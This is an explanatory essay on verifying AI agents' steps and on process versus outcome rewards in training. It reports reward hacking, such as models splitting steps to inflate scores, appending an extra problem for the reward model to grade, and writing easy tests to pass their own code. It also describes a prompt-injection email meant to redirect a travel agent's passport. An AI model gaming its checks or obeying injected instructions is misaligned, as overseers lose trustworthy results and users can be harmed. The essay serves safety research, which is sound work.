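Anchan and Sen's model includes checks in theory. A check that would normally catch 90% of errors catches only 45% if it shares the worker's blind spot half of the time. For a step that fails 5% of the time, one retry after each detected error reduces the failure rate to 2.9% with that check and to 0.7% with an independent one. Over 20 steps, the chance of success is 36% with no checks, 56% with checks that share blind spots, and 86% with independent checks. Anchan and Sen suspect that a checker with a fresh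 context shares fewer blind spots than an agent reviewing its own work, but they haven't tested this.

### Checking the steps but not how they fit together

Checks on individual steps can all pass while the plan that connects them is wrong. Afoud and Wu (2026), in *VReAct*, studied agents that alternate between reasoning and using tools. Their design separately checks each step, whether the results of the steps fit together, and the final answer. The pilot study left out the check on whether the results fit together.

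The pilot compared five versions of the agent over 47 runs, using the language model Llama 3.1 8B and five questions that each required four linked facts. Most of the checks were short pieces of ordinary code that could test, for example, whether an answer was of the right type.

| Version | Runs | Correct | No answer | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Plain agent with a plan | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
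| Checks, no plan | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Checks and a plan | 10 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Checks, a plan and AI judges | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

Adding a plan to the agent with checks cut its correct answers from 8 to 1. For one question, the agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored for England the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The correct answer is Sebastian Cabot. The agent correctly found that Esparza was born in Guadalajara, Mexico. Following its plan, it then looked for a navigator connected with that region and found the wrong man. In the next step, it had to find who had explored the east coast of "the region" found in the previous step, although that step had returned a person. The agent answered James Cook.

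Each result passed its own check because it was the right type of answer for that step and appeared in the source material. A check between the steps could have compared the person one step returned with the region the next step needed, without using a language model. The MIT gateway failed in a similar way, because the checks covered each link but not what happened between links.

But the missing check may not explain the whole fall. The plan also split a budget of 12 actions among four subtasks, leaving three for each, just enough to search, read and answer. Most planned runs failed at the first or second subtask, so a better check on how the results fitted together might have come too late to help. Afoud and Wu would have to add the missing check to find out.

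The sample is also very small. The paper reports that repeating the runs with checks gave exactly the same results, so ten runs provide little more evidence than five. That report is hard to reconcile with a total of one correct answer, because exact repetition would give an even number. The versions with checks also refused to repeat an identical action, which could by itself have stopped the plain agents' endless loops, so the rise from 0 to 8 isn't clearly due to the checks. In the version with AI judges, the plan judge rejected every plan it was given, and the agent then worked without a plan. With the plan judge switched off, both runs failed.

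The pilot gives a reason to try checks in ordinary code before AI judges. The code checks rejected 24 results, and 8 of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. The AI judges rejected three results, and one of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. The code checks required no extra calls to a language model, so their cost would be far below the limit for the 20-step task even at 99% success. In one case, the judges caught an agent that had returned a placeholder instead of an answer, and Afoud and Wu then wrote a three-line check for it.

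### Steps that need a check whatever it costs

The comparison assumes that a failed attempt wastes only work. If the seventh of 20 steps sends a payment, an overseer who restarts after each failed final check will send 2.8 payments on average. The overseer has to check an irreversible action like this before it happens, because by the time of a later check the money may already be with the wrong person.

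Overseers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the order of the steps. The workers prepare everything they can undo, the overseer checks the result, and someone sends the payment only after that check. The file transfer works this way, since the program marks the transfer complete only after the checksums match. But some irreversible actions have to happen in the middle of a task, such as sending a passport to a consulate to get a visa.

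Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, separate rules that must hold throughout a task from the goal that the agent must reach by the end. In their example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract sets these conditions:

| Condition | When the agent must prove it |
|---|---|
| Spending commitments, including fees, never exceed €2,000 | Before every action |
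| The passport goes only to the consulate | Before every action |
| Every booked hotel has a rating of at least 7 out of 10 | Before every action |
| Hotels are booked for all three nights, and the consulate has granted the visa | Once, to collect the €300 fee |

The agent works inside a program called the Airlock, which holds the passport and the fee and controls every tool the agent can use. Before each action, the agent must supply a formal proof that the action will follow the rules, whatever the outside world does in response. The Airlock checks the proof and blocks the action if the proof fails. If the rules hold at the start and every action preserves them, they hold throughout, like a loop invariant. The Airlock also enforces the rules between actions.

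In the example, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating twice, gets a 5 both times, and moves on to another hotel. Later, the agent receives a malicious email with instructions to send the passport to another address. The Airlock blocks this without needing to recognise the email as an attack. The agent then asks for payment while the visa is pending, and the Airlock blocks the request until the consulate has granted the visa.

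A final check is still necessary when every action is checked, because the agent could spend €1,900 on the first two nights without breaking any rule and then find no suitable hotel for the third. The earlier checks are also necessary, because a final check, even with an accurate log, would reveal a leak of the passport too late to prevent it.

Some rules could be checked either before each action or at the end. If the family can cancel hotel bookings for free and cares only about where they finally stay, they could check the ratings once at the end, and the agent could hold a provisional booking while it looked for something better. They need to check the passport rule before every action.

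Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the rules hold for any agent, even a malicious one, but the guarantee depends on what the parties put into the contract. If the description of the booking tool leaves out a cancellation fee, the Airlock could accept a valid proof for a booking that takes the family over budget. Hotel ratings come from an AI model that both sides choose in advance, and its ratings count as correct under the contract. The parties also have to trust the proof checker and the rest of the Airlock's software.

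Writing such a contract takes a lot of work, although the parties could reuse parts of it for common tasks such as payments. Without one, the overseer could ask a person to approve each action. Ciliberto and colleagues object that this defeats much of the purpose of delegating, but the objection is weaker if the person approves only the few actions that can't be undone.

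## Rewarding final answers or individual steps in training

An overseer who uses a faulty check once may accept one wrong answer, but a developer who trains an AI model with that check can teach the model to produce the kind of wrong answer that the check accepts.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts many problems, a program or a person gives each attempt a score called a *reward*, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Suppose some trick gets wrong programs past a test suite, and the model uses it in 2% of its attempts before training. On problems that the model solves properly 10% of the time, five out of six rewards go to proper solutions, but on problems that it can't solve, every reward goes to the trick. Training makes the trick more common on those problems and perhaps on others too, so the false-accept rate after training may be far higher than the rate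 measured before it. The model also learns to avoid correct methods that the tests wrongly reject.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the steps

An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

R_out = 1 if the check accepts the answer, and 0 otherwise.

A *process reward* adds up a score for each of the T steps in the solution:

R_proc = r1 + r2 + … + rT.

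Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two 6s, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is invalid and would also turn 12/24 into 1/4. An outcome reward gives full marks for 16/64 and so encourages the crossing-out, while a process reward gives nothing for that step. With enough fractions like 12/24 in the training problems, the outcome reward would eventually discourage the method too, but this would take many attempts, whereas one step label discourages it immediately.

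According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, process rewards are harder to collect, and easier to exploit if the developer specifies them badly.

Often no program can score the work exactly, so developers train a second AI model, a *reward model*, to predict the score. An *outcome reward model* learns from whole solutions that people or programs have labelled right or wrong, while a *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps. Both can give wrong scores, unlike an exact check such as multiplying two factors to see whether they produce the original number.

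### The first comparisons

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, compared training on final answers with training on individual steps, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer contained a faulty step. Training on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as training on steps, and needed fewer labels. But getting the steps right required either step labels or a learned reward model that imitated them.

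Their methods improved on the best earlier results, cutting final-answer error from 16.8% to 12.7% and reasoning error among solutions with correct final answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. A developer who looked only at final answers would have seen little reason to pay for labels on individual steps.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used the harder MATH collection and found that feedback on individual steps improved final answers too. They paid people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to the first mistake. This produced 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. A model based on GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked one solution per problem. The process reward model scored a solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. It picked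 a correct answer for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model.

The two reward models were trained on very different data. Labellers for the process reward model mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier process reward model had scored highly, while the outcome reward model was trained on about ten times as many solutions, chosen at random. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and used their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Training on step labels worked best at every amount of data. Labels for whole solutions came second when the large model supplied them, and last when they came from checking the final answer, because that check marks solutions like the one for 16/64 as correct.

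These experiments tested how well a reward model selects from solutions that another model has already written. They did not use the reward model to train the solver. Training the solver this way is harder because it learns whatever raises its score, including mistakes the reward model has never seen. Lightman and colleagues also graded the selected solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% doesn't show how many had valid reasoning.

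### Two choices by DeepSeek

*DeepSeek-R1*, published in January 2025 by the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes training a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with rewards based almost entirely on final answers. A program checked answers to mathematics problems against known ones and ran tests on code, and the only other reward was for using the required format. During training, the model's score on an American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

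DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for rejecting them. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is right is hard, since automatic labels were unsatisfactory and human labeling takes too much work at scale. Third, a model in training learns to exploit a learned judge, so the developer has to keep retraining the judge. DeepSeek still found process reward models good at ranking finished solutions, the use that Lightman and colleagues had tested.

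All three are reasons against using a trained model to judge loosely defined steps. They don't apply to a proof assistant such as Lean, which defines the steps and checks each one exactly.

Ten months later, in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, DeepSeek argued that rewarding final answers was not enough for mathematics. A right answer doesn't guarantee a valid derivation, and many problems have no final answer to compare. If the task is to prove that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n, the conclusion is already given, so only the proof can be right or wrong.

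DeepSeek trained one model as a verifier, which reads a proof in ordinary mathematical language, lists its flaws and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. These scores served as rewards for training a second model to write proofs. The verifier could earn its reward by giving the right score and inventing flaws to justify it, so DeepSeek added another check on whether the flaws were real. As the proof-writing model improved, its mistakes became harder to find, so DeepSeek used more computing to check the difficult proofs and retrained the verifier on the results. The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students.

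The reward here is a single score for a whole proof, but the verifier has to read the steps to give it. A developer can therefore judge the process without rewarding each step separately, and so doesn't have to define what counts as a step.

### What newer experiments found

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, compared the two kinds of reward by training a very small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of steps whose calculation matched one in a worked solution, with a penalty for solutions that were much too long. An AI judge helped classify the errors, and the researchers checked whether the reasoning was valid on a sample of 45 questions.

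| Reward | Right final answers | Valid reasoning (45 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| Half steps, half answer | 57.4% | not given |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not given |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

Step rewards gave the most correct answers but the least valid reasoning, although Palandye and colleagues write in their abstract that step rewards improved both. The step-trained model's solutions tended to be long and contradict themselves, which makes sense if each matching calculation earns credit whether or not it agrees with the others. With 45 questions, the difference between 22% and 40% is only about eight solutions.

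This process reward includes some outcome reward, because the last calculation in a worked solution usually gives the answer. It also needs a worked solution for every problem, to check the model's steps against. If the worked solution multiplies 25 by 36 as 25 × 30 plus 25 × 6, a model that correctly calculates 100 × 9 gets no credit for that step.

The dip in the fourth row suggests that a little step reward can be worse than none, but another experiment suggests the opposite. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training a model with a reward for answers alone made it worse at abductive tasks, which involve inferring an explanation from observations. Giving steps a weight of 20% was enough to reverse this decline. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so neither gives a general rule for mixing the rewards.

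Models can also exploit the way a developer counts steps. Suppose the reward is the share of correct steps. A solution with three correct steps and one wrong one scores 75%. If the model splits each correct step into four trivial ones, it scores 12 out of 13, or 92%, with the same mistake. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports that models learned to do this. Under a different scoring rule, they learned to put the whole solution in one step and score one out of one. In a third case, the model added another problem to the end of its response, and the reward model graded that problem instead. The rewards were perfect, but accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

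Those failures came from particular designs. In the same project, a model trained with a learned judge of steps did better on competition mathematics than one trained with the correct answers. So DeepSeek's objection warns that learned judges can be exploited and that preventing this takes effort, but it doesn't prove that they can't work.

### Whether outcomes contain enough information

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked how much more data a learner needs if it sees only outcomes. The learner is given a set of previously collected solutions, each with H steps and a total score. The total is the sum of the steps' true scores, which are hidden from the learner. It looks for the step scores that best reproduce the totals, then trains on them as if somebody had labelled the steps.

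This is like working out prices from receipts that show only totals. If apples and bread cost 5, apples and milk cost 4, and bread and milk cost 3, then apples cost 3, bread costs 2 and milk costs 1. If everyone had bought apples and bread together, you couldn't work out their separate prices from the receipts. But a shopper who always buys both doesn't need to know the separate prices.

The learner therefore needs data that cover the choices it will later make. *Coverage* is measured by the ratio of how often something happens under the new method of choosing steps to how often it happened in the data. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, earlier choices don't affect the situation at later steps, and the data come from choosing at random. The new method always takes the first option. Each of its choices appears in half of the data, so the ratio for individual steps is 2. Its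 full sequence appears once in 2^20 solutions, so the ratio for whole solutions is about a million.

Researchers had expected learning from outcomes to depend on the second ratio. Jia and colleagues prove that it can depend on the first. Let C be the largest ratio for any step, n the number of solutions in the data, |R| the number of scoring rules the learner considers, and δ the permitted chance of failure. The error in predicting the total score of a new method is then at most a constant times

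H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n).

Learning from step labels also requires coverage of individual steps. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is "no more statistically difficult", up to polynomial factors in the horizon H (the number of steps). The extra data therefore grow at most like a fixed power of H, not exponentially. That growth can still be large. To keep the error bound constant, the amount of data has to grow like H³, which is a factor of 8,000 for 20 steps. The amount actually needed may be much lower, because the formula gives only an upper limit.

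The result is weaker for language models. If a model's situation is all the text it has written so far, that text includes every earlier choice. The last step of a solution then appears in the data only if the whole solution does, and C in the example rises from 2 to about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when they discuss methods that treat each token as a step. Their formula still holds, but it guarantees little. It gives a stronger guarantee for tasks such as moving a robot, where many different histories lead to the same position.

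The theorem also doesn't address whether the reasoning is valid. If the total score for 16/64 is 1 because the answer is right, the learner has no reason to give crossing out the 6s a low score. More data can show that the method fails on other fractions, but it wouldn't reveal a faulty step that always led to right answers. Uesato and colleagues measured reasoning errors of this sort. The theorem also takes the scores as given, so if a test suite accepts a trick, the learner will correctly conclude that the trick earns points.

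Jia and colleagues prove a further result about creating step rewards from outcomes. A developer can stop a solution after a step, have a model finish it many times, and record how often the answer is right. The reward for a step should be the change in this success rate. Using the rate itself can teach the wrong thing, as an example with two possible openings shows:

| | Success rate at the start | After the opening | After the best second step | Sum of the two later rates | Sum of the changes |
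|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe opening | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.2 |
| Better opening | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.4 |

The second opening can lead to certain success, but adding up the success rates would favour the first. Adding up the changes in success rate always gives the final rate minus the starting rate, so it favours whatever succeeds most often.

### When the outcome says little about an early step

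*The Critical Horizon* (Emadi, 2026) reaches a much less encouraging conclusion about learning from outcomes. Suppose a partial solution is either good or bad, and each later step has a 10% chance of switching it from one to the other. The effect of the original difference shrinks to 80% of its size after one step and to about 1% after 20. Detecting it then takes roughly 7,500 times as many outcomes as judging the partial solution immediately.

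In general, let k be the number of steps that remain, and let Δ² measure how much difference the step makes at first. Let η (eta) be the largest share of that measure that can survive each later step, which is 0.64 in the example. To tell a good step from a bad one with a total error rate of ε, the learner needs at least

n = (1 − ε)² / (η^k × Δ²)

outcomes, as long as the signal is weak. The *critical horizon* is the largest k that a given n allows. With a million outcomes and a Δ² of 0.1, it is about 110 steps if η is 0.9 and about 32 if η is 0.7. Collecting twice as many outcomes adds only about seven steps in the first case and two in the second.

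This is consistent with Jia and colleagues' guarantee, which includes C. Emadi argues that in long tasks where every step may fail, C grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a task requires 200 correct steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time. Only about one attempt in 28,500 succeeds, so nearly every attempt gets an outcome of zero, however good its early steps were.

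The learner's goal also differs between the two papers. Jia and colleagues want it to find a method of choosing steps that scores well overall, while Emadi wants it to judge whether one particular step was good. In the switching example, a step whose effect has almost vanished hardly matters to someone who cares only about the answer, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants the reasoning to be valid.

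Emadi's bound treats the uncertain step in isolation. But a model may make the same arithmetic mistake near the end of one solution and near the start of another, and what it learns from the first may help with the second. Emadi confirmed the predicted decay in simulations, but these were built to satisfy the theory's assumptions, so they don't show how fast the signal fades in real reasoning.

Generating more attempts from the same starting point has limited benefit because the attempts resemble each other. On GSM8K, Emadi found that any number of them carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Occasional step labels help more, since each one gives the learner a new signal about the steps just before it. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout the task, the labels work best when evenly spaced, and a task of H steps needs at least ⌈H/h⌉ − 1 of them, where h is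 the critical horizon. A factory with 50 production stages, 10,000 test items, an η of 0.85 and a Δ² of 0.2 has a critical horizon of about 47, so it needs one intermediate inspection. If η is 0.90, the horizon is 72 and the final test may be enough.

Rewarding a solution by adding up its step scores can cause a problem when every step has to be right, because a 100-step solution with one fatal mistake still gets 99% of the marks. Lightman and colleagues avoided this by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct.

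In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims a smaller gap. Guo estimates that a model learning to judge solutions of n steps needs about n/ln n times as much data with outcome labels as with step labels, or 6.7 times as much for 20 steps. The gap exists only if different ways of reasoning can produce the same answers. Guo notes that this result is compatible with the theorem of Jia and colleagues, which allows a polynomial gap, because the factor is smaller than n.

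However, the ratio doesn't follow from the two error bounds in Guo's theorem. With T training examples, the error is at most d × n × ln(T/n)/T for step labels and at most d × n × ln(T)/T for outcomes, where n is the number of steps and d measures the complexity of the judging task. For 20 steps and 10,000 examples, the outcome bound is about 1.5 times the step bound. Guo also reports a measured ratio of 4.8 on MATH, where the formula predicts 5.4. That measurement is better evidence than the theorem, but it comes from one benchmark.

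Even a short task can need step rewards if the rule that links its steps to the outcome is complicated enough. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) studied learners that choose what to try next. Outcome rewards were again enough under a coverage condition. But they also constructed a two-step task where, with only outcome rewards, the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with d, the number of quantities in the scoring rule. With a reward for each step, it grows only like d².

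### The safety argument for rewarding steps

Even if outcomes contain enough information, a developer may not want a model to learn everything that raises its score. Ought, which wanted a supervisor to judge each step of a forecast, argued that this would also be safer. It reasoned that people can't write down a complete measure of what they want, so they reward results that look good. As systems become more capable, they will find it easier to score well by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions than by doing the work. If people instead understand each part's job and judge how well the part does it, there is no final measure to game. Ought calls this "safety by construction".

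Giving a system separate parts with sensible names doesn't guarantee that people can understand what each part does. Ought's example is MuZero, a program that learned Go, chess and shogi without being given the rules. MuZero's training adjusts all its parts together to win games, so the part called the dynamics network need not represent the game in any way a person would recognise, even though its name suggests a model of how the game works.

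Ought concedes that training the whole system on a single measure can almost always improve that measure. One reader objected that developers would therefore face strong pressure to train this way, whatever the safety benefits of avoiding it. Another replied that developers also worry about how such a system behaves in unfamiliar situations. Three years later, DeepSeek chose to train R1-Zero on final answers, which fits the first reader's prediction.

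Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind proposed a compromise called *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, a step gets credit for everything that follows, so the model learns to maximise

r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_H.

Under MONA, it learns to maximise only

r_t + a_t,

where a_t is an overseer's judgment, made in advance, of how useful the step will be. The overseer looks ahead, but the model gets no reward for what actually happens later.

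In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that almost any program would pass, because easy tests led to a reward at the next step. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests depended only on the overseer's approval, and the model didn't learn to make them easy. The overseer didn't have to detect the plan, because the reward for passing the tests no longer reinforced writing easy ones.

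MONA prevents only gaming that takes several steps. If a single step can fool the overseer, the model can still learn to take it. And if the overseer bases approval on how similar steps turned out before, later results start to influence the reward again.

### When the judge of the steps is wrong

A person or model that judges steps can reject good ones. The usual proof that the square root of 2 is not a fraction begins by supposing that it is one. A judge who saw only that line would mark it false, although the proof depends on it. Emadi likewise argues that some work can only be inspected at the end, because a step that looks irregular may be valid in context. Showing the judge the whole proof solves this problem, but then judging one step takes as much reading as judging the proof.

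A judge who wrongly rejects 1% of correct steps will reject at least one step in about 18% of correct 20-step solutions. In training, these rejections will fall mostly on unfamiliar methods, and the model will learn to stop using those methods. Lightman and colleagues let their labellers mark a step as negative for being "unreasonable" as well as for being incorrect, which leaves room for this bias.

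Experts can misjudge a good step. In the best-known example, from 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators at first took for a mistake. AlphaGo went on to win the game. It had learned partly by playing against itself and being rewarded for winning. If its training had rewarded only moves those commentators approved of, it would probably have learned not to play that one.

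MONA has the same drawback. It gives a plan no reward for working if the overseer didn't see in advance why it would work, whether the plan is an honest discovery or a trick. In Go, a developer can safely reward the result because the rules determine who has won and the program can't change them. But if a coding agent takes a step its overseer doesn't understand and then passes the tests, it may have found either a better method or a fault in the tests.
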